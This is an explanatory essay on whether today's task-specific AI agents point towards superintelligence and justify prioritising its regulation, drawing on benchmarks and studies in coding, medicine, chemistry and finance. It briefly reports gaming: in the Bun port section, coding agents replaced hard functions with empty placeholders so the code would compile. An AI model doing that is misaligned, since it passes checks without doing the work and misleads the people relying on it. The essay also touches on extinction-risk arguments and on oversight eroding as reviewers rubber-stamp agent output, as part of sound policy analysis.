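# Do AI Agents Give Grounds to Fear Superintelligence and to Regulate It First?

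## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and using tools, with limited human direction. A plain chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent asked to repair a program reads the files, changes them, runs the tests, and goes back to the files if a test fails. Companies now sell agents to programmers, biologists, hospitals and banks. Their spread has revived an older argument that AI far more capable than any person is coming, that it would be dangerous, and that governments should prioritize regulating it over other matters.

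Two products of the American company Anthropic show why today's agents are relevant to that argument. Claude Code writes and repairs software, and Claude Science, released in June 2026, assists laboratory researchers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), users work with a "generalist coordinating agent" that has more than 60 skills and connectors for genomics, proteomics, cheminformatics and neighbouring fields, while a second agent checks citations and calculations. The two products have different buyers and tools but share the same models. Anthropic's web page for the product, *Claude Science (beta)*, describes it as an app and "not a model", which runs on the same Claude models that a customer's subscription already includes.

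The shared part is the base model, the trained model an agent runs on. The part that differs is the scaffold, the software around the base model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action. In this loop, the scaffold passes the goal and a list of available tools to the model, the model outputs the next action, and the scaffold carries out that action and feeds back the result. The cycle repeats until the work is done or a person stops it.

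This case may show that a single general system already exists and its makers sell it under several names, or that a general model is of limited use to a biologist until engineers have built dozens of connectors for it. Mackenzie reported in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, had early access to Claude Science and called it his first experience with a truly agentic AI made for his field. Earlier Claude models had been on sale for years by then.

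### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions.

1. Task-specific agents, which companies build or deploy for one kind of work, are spreading and improving.
2. They are precursors of general agents, which could pursue goals across most kinds of cognitive work without anyone rebuilding them for each.
3. General agents would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields.
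4. Such systems would by default be dangerous, that is, unless somebody finds and applies a way to make them safe.
5. So fear of them is warranted.
6. So regulating them should take priority.

Premises 1 to 3 are about what is coming, and the evidence for them is usage figures, capability tests and forecasts. Premise 4 is about what the systems would do once they existed, and step 6 is about law. People who argue about superintelligence often confuse these questions. They may treat a doubt about when it will arrive as a doubt about whether it is dangerous, or treat a frightening scenario as a case for a particular law.

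Neither conclusion follows from the premises alone. Step 5 needs a premise about values (5a), that a danger this large and this probable merits fear. Suppose that premise 1 is secure and that a reader gives premise 2 a 70% chance of being true, premise 3 a 70% chance if premise 2 holds, and premise 4 a 70% chance if both hold. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. At 90% for each it is 73%, and at 30% it is under 3%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they are minimums for the danger, since general agents might be developed in a way that doesn't build on today's products. Whether one chance in three, or one in forty, is enough for fear depends on how heavily a person weighs an unlikely but enormous loss, which measurements of AI agents can't settle.

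Step 6 depends on a policy premise, 6a, that regulation would reduce the danger without unacceptable downsides and would do more good than the other things legislators could do with the same time and authority. Someone could be very afraid of the danger and still reject 6a because they expect the rules to fail, entrench the largest companies, or crowd out action on harms that people already suffer.

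A person can also doubt premise 3 and still want rules for agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the philosophers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue for oversight in proportion to an agent's properties, and their argument would hold even if superintelligence never came. The problems they address include accidents, misuse and who is liable when an agent causes harm.

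### Where the argument comes from

Each part of the argument is older than today's AI agents. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and he called the runaway improvement that would result an "intelligence explosion". Premise 3 comes from his argument. Premise 4 owes most of its modern form to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a system could be extremely capable and still pursue goals that no human would endorse. The shortest public version came in May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton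 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence contains no mechanism and no mention of agents, superintelligence or law. As testimony, it shows that well-informed people take something like premise 4 seriously. Some critics thought the executives' signatures were good publicity for their own products, though they could also be treated as an admission against interest. In the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, came closer to step 6 by calling for guardrails, new institutions and as much effort as the world has spent on the risk of nuclear war.

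A recent version of the argument, the legal scholar Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), starts from existing agents. It takes Claude Code as a sign of where the technology is heading and says that contemporary agents "are not the terminal point" of autonomous computing. Kolt bases this on the leading companies' declared aims and on the abilities and wide use of their agents. The companies' aims are evidence of what they are attempting, which is weaker than evidence of what they will achieve. Kolt claims only that superintelligence "may, at some point, become possible", cites sceptics who doubt that it is feasible or desirable, and asks what would happen to the legal order if it came.

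### Agents, AGI and superintelligence

Computer scientists have never agreed on what an agent is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Shavit and colleagues proposed a much narrower definition in 2023. It requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Claude Code meets this definition, unlike a thermostat. Premise 1 is interesting only on a narrower definition of this sort, because agents in the broad sense were spreading long before modern AI. "Goal" here describes behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that an artificial agent need not have beliefs or desires that resemble a person's.

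An agent can be task-specific because of how its makers trained it, like a chess program that can do nothing else, or because of how a company deploys it, like Claude Science. Deployment sets only a loose limit. Anthropic notes in its documentation, for example, that Claude Science also supports engineering, mathematics and the social sciences. A general agent would have no limit of either kind, or one so broad that it hardly mattered. Not everyone expects such an agent. The researcher Eric Drexler describes an alternative in which many specialised AI services do the work and no single general agent needs to exist.

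Premise 2 depends on the word "precursor", which has three senses that each need their own evidence. An earlier system can show that a later one is feasible, supply a component of it, or help to cause it. Claude Code might be a precursor in any of these senses, because it shows what current methods can do, its base model could be used inside a broader agent, and AI researchers can use it to write the code for their next model.

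Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary widely. OpenAI's charter, which Kolt quotes, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, the physicist Aguirre (2025) defines "full" AGI as AI that performs at top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks, and observes that no single human does this. He also objects to the phrase "human level", because people differ enormously in any given skill and an AI system may be far ahead of them in one skill and well behind in another. All these definitions mainly concern competence. A system that only answers questions could meet the standard used here, so an AGI need not be an agent.

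Definitions of superintelligence differ, and the difference affects the argument. Kolt uses the term for AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. Aguirre reserves it for systems that far surpass humans in every domain and beat even the combined expertise of many people. Kolt's superintelligence is very nearly OpenAI's AGI, so on his definition premise 3 is a short step, and a successful general agent might already qualify as superintelligent. On Aguirre's definition, or the one in premise 3 above, an agent that does most human work is still far from superintelligence, and anyone making the argument has to explain how AI would get from one to the other. A statute would need a more precise definition than any of these.

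### Four dimensions, and the combination that worries people

The question "How agentic is it?" is too coarse here, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace it with four questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. The paper adapts its scale of autonomy from the one car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. At level 3, a system does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. At level 5, it has no oversight, which the paper describes as undesirable unless the system is contained, limited in its abilities and reliably aligned with what people want.

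Efficacy is an agent's power to affect the world. It combines the strength of the agent's influence with the kind of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, mediated (where a human must carry out whatever the system proposes) or physical. The matrix that sets the efficacy level amounts to adding 1, 2 or 3 points for influence to 0, 1 or 2 for the environment, except that a system that can only observe always gets 0. Strong control of a physical environment therefore scores 5.

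At the lowest level of goal complexity, an agent directly pursues a single aim. At higher levels it balances and orders many subgoals, and at the highest it generates its own goals. Generality measures the range of tasks an agent can handle. An agent at level 1 handles one task, at level 3 several different domains, at level 4 most human cognitive domains, and at the highest level all of them.

The table places four systems on these scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go and is similar enough to a chess engine to stand in for one. They also scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model that is the closest system in their paper to a coding agent.

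| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for AlphaGo |
| Translation service | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | Estimate from their definitions |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Their scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| Hypothetical general agent | 4 or 5 | 3 to 5, depending on its access | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | Estimate from their definitions |

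The scores are judgements, and some are debatable. AlphaGo has complete mastery of its simulated board, which should give it an efficacy of 3 under the matrix. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it 1 because, they argue, it can affect only the outcome of a game. The coding agent's 3 also looks low. An agent that deletes a live database has changed the world without a human intermediary or a physical body, and none of the three environments obviously covers that case.

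Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same base model can have quite different profiles under different scaffolds. An agent's autonomy in particular depends partly on the permissions it is given. Claude Science users approve each new folder, network host and remote job. An Anthropic study reported by The Decoder found that new Claude Code users let the agent proceed without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

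A high score on one or two scales is evidently not enough to make a system worrying. The chess engine has the same autonomy score as the coding agent, but nobody worries about it. Waymo's driverless car scores higher than either, with 4 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, but it can only drive. Aguirre worries about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Familiar systems have only one or two of these properties. A chess engine is superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot is general but leaves each action to its user. He argues that only humans now have all three at a high level, so a machine that had them could replace people wholesale, which existing software cannot do. He thinks that AI lacking at least one of the three would still be disruptive, but that people could govern it as they govern other powerful technologies.

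Aguirre's third property covers how well a system performs, which none of the four scales measures. The generality scale stops at the full range of human tasks, so an agent that did all of them passably would receive the same 5 as one that did them all better than any living human. The scales therefore can't show whether an agent is superintelligent. Aguirre's triad, however, leaves out efficacy. A brilliant general agent confined to a sealed simulation would have little effect on anything outside it while it remained confined.

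Aguirre describes his categories as points on continuous spectra, so the dangerous region has no sharp boundary. A coding agent is already some way towards it if it works at expert level in its own field, manages several other agents and runs for long stretches without approval. The claim that the danger lies where the three properties meet is a more exact version of premise 4, and Aguirre still has to supply evidence for it.

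## What AI agents do in programming, healthcare, chemistry and finance

Premise 1 claims that task-specific agents are spreading and improving. The spread is easy to show. Around the start of 2025, Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* described the agents then available as mostly limited to monotonous work such as writing code or filing expense reports. Within eighteen months, companies were selling agents to laboratories and banks, and one engineer had used dozens of them to translate more than half a million lines of code in 11 days. Improvement is harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from tests, and an agent can do very well on a test while making little difference to anyone outside the test.

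### How an agent works through a task

The loop between base model and scaffold is much the same in all four fields. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple version, which the research organisation uses to test coding agents on real software faults. The first prompt describes the fault, says where the code is, lists the available tools (a command line and two file editors) and sets a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The model then takes one action at a time on a sealed-off system, such as searching the files for an error message. After each action, the scaffold sends the model the whole record of the work so far and reminds it of the remaining budget. Once the model submits its repair or uses up the budget, Epoch AI runs the project's tests on the result.

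The base model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold resends the full record each time. If every step adds k tokens, the model has processed about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens after n steps. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the total is about five million tokens, so long tasks cost far more to run than short ones.

Mistakes also build up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from an error, completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents do recover when a tool's output exposes the error. A crash exposes a programming error within seconds, but the effects of an error on a patient or a dish of cells may take days to appear. Financial markets respond at once, but mostly with noise. This difference explains much of why agents are further along in programming than in other fields.

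Improvement can also come from the scaffold. In February 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt its scaffold and test environments, changed its token limits, and reran key models. The same models scored significantly higher.

### Programming

The best-known test of coding agents is SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023. They collected resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and asked models to write the fixes. The best model they tried, Claude 2, fixed about 2% of the bugs. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent it marketed as an AI software engineer, and reported that Devin had fixed nearly 14% of a sample from the test. That August OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that experienced engineers had selected from 1,699 as fair and clearly described. By early 2026 the best score on it was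 80.9%.

OpenAI then abandoned the test. Its engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4% of them, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't specify. The audit covered only hard problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but the faulty problems still make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. An agent that had never seen the answers might have struggled to score much above 84%.

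Many models had seen some of the problems. Given a short hint about one problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix a human had written, and OpenAI recovered similar details from models made by Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lower an agent's score and exposure to the answers raises it, and nobody knows the net effect.

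OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some faults made tasks unfairly hard, and others let incomplete repairs pass. Even if the models had gone from failing every broken task to passing it without any real improvement, about 27 of the 57 points gained would remain. Coding agents did improve over those months, but the test can't show exactly how much.

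Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one working programmers apply. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined this gap in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four people who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, which the projects had already adopted, so METR scaled the agents' results against that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests. Some had poor style, and others broke something else or failed to fix the fault. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise and resubmit, and the newest model in the study dates from September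 2025. METR doesn't interpret the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

#### The port of Bun

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used Claude Code to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The work took 11 days and used about $165,000 of model time at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

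Sumner first spent about three hours working out rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. He tested them on three files, then had the agents translate all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece, two others received only the finished change and the instruction to find faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Agents sharing a folder undid each other's work, and when Sumner asked for code that would compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders. He dealt with such problems by rewriting the agents' instructions, and he monitored the process for most of the 11 days.

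The new version passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes over a million checks, before Sumner adopted it. Users and developers later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Sumner is an interested party, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Part of his account has outside support, because the programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained an unreleased version of Bun, as Sumner had claimed.

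The task suited agents unusually well because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests didn't depend on the programming language. Most software projects start with no such specification or tests.

#### From code to finished software

Estimates of how much agents improve productivity vary with the study method. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, because the developers and tasks that benefited most were missing from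 the experiment.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the earlier research.

In a larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less common. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

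| What the study counted | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of activity without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. A standard form of such a model is

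Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the output of a stage, X is the material arriving from the stage before, and H is the human work of checking and deciding. The number ρ fixes how easily one input can replace the other. The study's estimate of that ease, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, corresponds to ρ = −3. The equal weights of ½ are an illustrative choice. If X and H both start at 1, tripling the supply of code raises output by 24%, and an infinite supply raises it by only 26%. More code soon stops helping unless people can review more of it or agents take over the reviewing too.

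The study also covered four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study isn't a randomised trial, and it omits most software that companies write for internal use.

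*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that set its developers a target of doubling their output with AI. Ten months after the announcement, pull requests per developer had nearly doubled, and working longer explained at most a fifth of the increase. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. Automated review soon covered more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers chose how heavily to use the tools, so the study can't establish exactly how much of the increase AI caused. It does show how an agent can gain autonomy in practice without anyone deciding to grant it, because approval means little when reviewers don't have time to read the code.

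### Healthcare

Diagnostic programs have long done well in tests but changed little in hospitals. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, experts judged 65% of its recommendations for ten meningitis cases acceptable. None of the five infectious-disease specialists given the same cases on paper scored as high. MYCIN never entered routine use. Doctors had to type in the facts of each case by hand, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for its mistakes.

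A recent system works much more like an agent. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The agent starts with a short description of the patient and must ask questions or order tests, each of which has a price. A second model reveals findings from the full record only on request. The agent is one base model playing a panel of doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost. The best configuration reached the right diagnosis in 85.5% of cases, against an average of 20% for 21 practising doctors.

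The comparison makes the machine look better than it is. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers barred them from consulting search engines, reference books or colleagues. The journal chooses cases because they are rare and instructive, and every case has a definite answer, whereas a family doctor's hardest decision is often whether the patient is ill at all. The exercise also supplied accurate findings for every question the agent asked, but real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly.

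Results with real patients are less dramatic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health, which had developed an AI tool with OpenAI. The tool read the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible errors, and the clinician made every decision. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, with no statistically significant difference. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper. The study is still some of the best evidence that AI can help in ordinary care, though the tool had very little autonomy.

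AI models can be much less useful to patients who consult them directly than their test results suggest. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever source they normally would. Users left out important details, and they often failed to pick the right answer from several that a model offered. The study used chat models from 2024. Newer models may ask users better questions, though higher scores on medical examinations wouldn't show this.

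In some places, deployment is moving ahead of this evidence. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which a company's AI system renews certain repeat prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, once doctors have checked an initial batch. Utah presumably started there because renewing a known prescription is a far narrower job than diagnosis.

### Chemistry

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for chemistry agents, and both ran on GPT-4, a general model not built for laboratory work. Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow by connecting GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, including programs that predict reactions and check whether a substance is hazardous. It planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and an automated laboratory carried out the plans. Boiko and colleagues built Coscientist, which searched the web, read equipment manuals and wrote the code that controlled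 laboratory robots. It used these abilities to carry out and improve a well-known family of reactions that join carbon atoms.

The ChemCrow team also compared ChemCrow's answers with those of GPT-4 working without tools. Human chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers, but GPT-4, when used as the marker, rated the answers without tools higher, although they were sometimes plainly wrong as well as fluent. Marking by a model can therefore miss the errors that matter to chemists.

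The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had a similar measurement problem. In 2023 its builders reported that AI-controlled robots had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. The system proposed a recipe, robots mixed and heated the powders, software identified the product from its X-ray pattern, and the system revised any recipe that had failed. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials, because the software had misidentified some products and others were already known. The robots had worked as intended, but a system that uses measurements to revise its recipes needs those measurements to be correct.

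More recent agents have run experiments on a much larger scale. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a system in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the best previous method. The companies were reporting on their own product, the result covers only one protein, and people still prepared materials and supervised the equipment. The problem also suited this approach because it had a single number to improve, which machines could measure thousands of times.

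Claude Science is mostly for reading papers, analysing data and planning, rather than lab work. An agent can be useful for these tasks, but a person or a robot must still carry out the experiments that determine whether its plans succeed.

### Finance

Software traded autonomously long before language models existed. In 2001, IBM researchers put simple bidding programs and human volunteers in the same laboratory market. The programs could only follow a few fixed rules, but they consistently made larger gains than the humans. Banks and funds have since used automated trading on a huge scale, so the new development in finance is agents that read documents and reason about them in words.

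*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard et al., 2025) tests financial analysis with 537 questions written with the help of financial professionals. Agents had to find company filings, extract the figures and calculate an answer. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right at an average cost of $3.79 a question. In September 2025 Anthropic reported about 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Progress was quick, but when nearly half the answers are wrong, an analyst has to check all of them, which may take as long as the original work.

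Trading results are even harder to interpret. Researchers usually test a trading agent on past prices, and a model trained on later news has already learned something about what happened next. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li et al., 2025) tested published strategies on more than 100 stocks over two decades, and most of the advantage that earlier papers had reported disappeared. The agents took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell.

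Live trading tests models on prices they can't already know. In the autumn of 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Two made money and four lost roughly 30% or more. Such a short contest is weak evidence of which model trades best, since luck could easily have produced the ranking. The results also don't support the idea that general skill with language and code leads directly to profit.

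Financial firms seem to have drawn a similar conclusion about autonomy. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of the British firms that responded were using AI, but only 2% of their uses were fully autonomous. The three largest suppliers provided 44% of the models that firms bought in. The survey predates the current generation of agents, so these figures may have changed a good deal.

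### Harm without general intelligence

An agent can hurt people without being general. In medicine, a modest error rate matters when hundreds of hospitals use the same software. The American company Epic built a program into its hospital record system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it at one large hospital, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Staff could ignore the program's predictions, but an agent that also ordered tests or adjusted treatment would act on its mistakes directly. Keeping a doctor in charge helps only if the doctor is still paying attention, and the hurried reviewers in the programming study suggest how that attention can fade.

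#### Misuse in the laboratory

In chemistry and biology, the worry is that people would deliberately use an agent to cause harm. Here too, a narrow system may be enough. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported that they had reversed the aim of a program for designing medicines, and that it then listed thousands of possible toxic molecules within hours. Most of the difficulty is in making the molecules, and the evidence on that step is more reassuring.

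Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to have access to the internet only, and 77 to have access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety filters switched off.

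Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. On the cell-growing task alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and 21 of the 22 intermediate steps were reached more often with AI than without.

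The participants' experience helps explain the result. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Reading instructions also doesn't teach a beginner to handle materials steadily or recognize a contaminated dish. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source, and participants with AI came to trust the models somewhat less as the weeks passed.

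The trial ran from June to August 2025 and tested chat assistance for beginners. It shows that a model's high scores on biology tests are weak evidence of what a novice can do with its help. The result doesn't carry over to the stronger models of 2026, to trained scientists, or to agents that control laboratory robots, which reduce the need for manual skill.

#### Correlated trading

In finance, AI agents that each act sensibly can do damage together. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that firms relying on similar models and data could increasingly trade in the same direction. It also warned about dependence on a few suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that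 make them more likely.

Firms' trading errors cancel out less when the firms use related models. Suppose that 100 firms each make errors of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the typical error in the average position is 10% of a single firm's. If the firms use related models and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is about 71%, and adding more firms hardly reduces it.

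It is uncertain whether agents built on language models would move together. In a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used such models to repeat a classic herding experiment, in which traders see a private signal and the choices of those before them. The models followed the crowd less often than people had, which would make markets calmer. But they did herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit, which is the instruction a real trading firm would give. The experiment tested individual decisions in an artificial market, so regulators can't use it to predict what would happen if many firms' agents had the same blind spot.

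The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how fast simple programs can interact. According to American market regulators, one investment fund used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

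*The Risks and Rewards of AI Agents Cut Across All Industries*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, uses the crash to argue for certifying advanced agents before release. It says that rules for single industries can't work because an agent may decide to enter a new industry in pursuit of its goals. The crash is poor evidence for that claim because the programs involved only traded. It is much better evidence that narrow software can cause a serious accident by following its owners' instructions exactly.

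## Whether specialised agents are precursors of general ones

Premise 2 claims that today's task-specific agents are precursors of agents able to do most kinds of cognitive work. This is separate from whether they do harm, since narrow software can do harm without leading to anything broader. One of the three senses of "precursor" introduced earlier, supplying a component of a later system, covers two cases. An agent may share its base model with a future general agent, or it may become one of many services that together do a general agent's work. Separating these cases gives four senses, and the premise can be true in any one of them while false in the others.

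| Sense of "precursor" | Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Success in many fields shows that the method is general | The method works in new fields that nobody picked for their suitability | Success stays in fields with plentiful text and quick checks |
| Technical | The agents share a base model, and only the scaffold is specialised | An existing model takes up a new trade after a change of tools and instructions | Each trade needs its own model, and gains in one don't carry over |
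| Compositional | Many narrow services joined together cover most tasks | A system that routes work among services completes unfamiliar jobs | Jobs keep failing in the gaps between services |
| Economic | Revenue and delegated work fund and reward more general systems | Developers spend income from agents on broader models, and buyers pay more for breadth | Buyers settle on cheap narrow tools, and investment follows them |

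### Deep Blue, AlphaFold and Claude Code

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, led to no general system. It examined about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chess chips and scored them with a formula that IBM's engineers and several grandmasters had adjusted by hand. The search method was decades old and had many uses, but all the knowledge built into the machine was about chess. Its victory showed that a machine could play chess at that level without general intelligence. Many people had assumed otherwise, so to them the victory looked like evidence that general machine intelligence was near.

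AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind announced in 2017, came closer to being a general player. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, by playing against itself. One learning procedure worked for all three games, which was good evidence that the method was general. But each game needed its own training run, and the network that played Go could not play chess.

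AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its second version finished far ahead of every other entrant in the field's main contest in 2020, and two of its creators shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. No unaided human could match its accuracy. Later versions handle more kinds of molecule, but AlphaFold still can't write a letter or plan an experiment, so high performance alone is evidently no sign that a system is becoming general. AlphaFold may be a precursor in the compositional sense, because a research agent can call it as a tool, but it isn't one in the technical sense.

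In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work such as sorting files and building spreadsheets, on the same foundations as its programming agent, Claude Code. The company had noticed that customers were already using Claude Code for slides and e-mail. Cowork needed a new interface and new safeguards, but not a new base model. Deep Blue could not have been adapted to office work in this way, because it was built only to play chess.

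Deep Blue and AlphaFold are specialised at their core, whereas most of what makes Claude Code a programmer's tool is in the scaffold. Premise 2, in its technical sense, is therefore nearly true by construction for agents that run on frontier models, and false for systems like AlphaFold. It remains uncertain how well a shared model performs outside the work its developers prepared it for. Developers train models on large collections of practice tasks in programming, finance and other trades. A model may do many jobs well because it has practised each of them, which wouldn't show that it can do a job it hasn't practised. The fairest test would be a trade for which nobody had written practice tasks, but outsiders rarely know which trades those are.

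### Whether capabilities rise together

The evidential sense depends on how far success in some fields predicts success in others. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting point. After s successes in n trials, and with no other information, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

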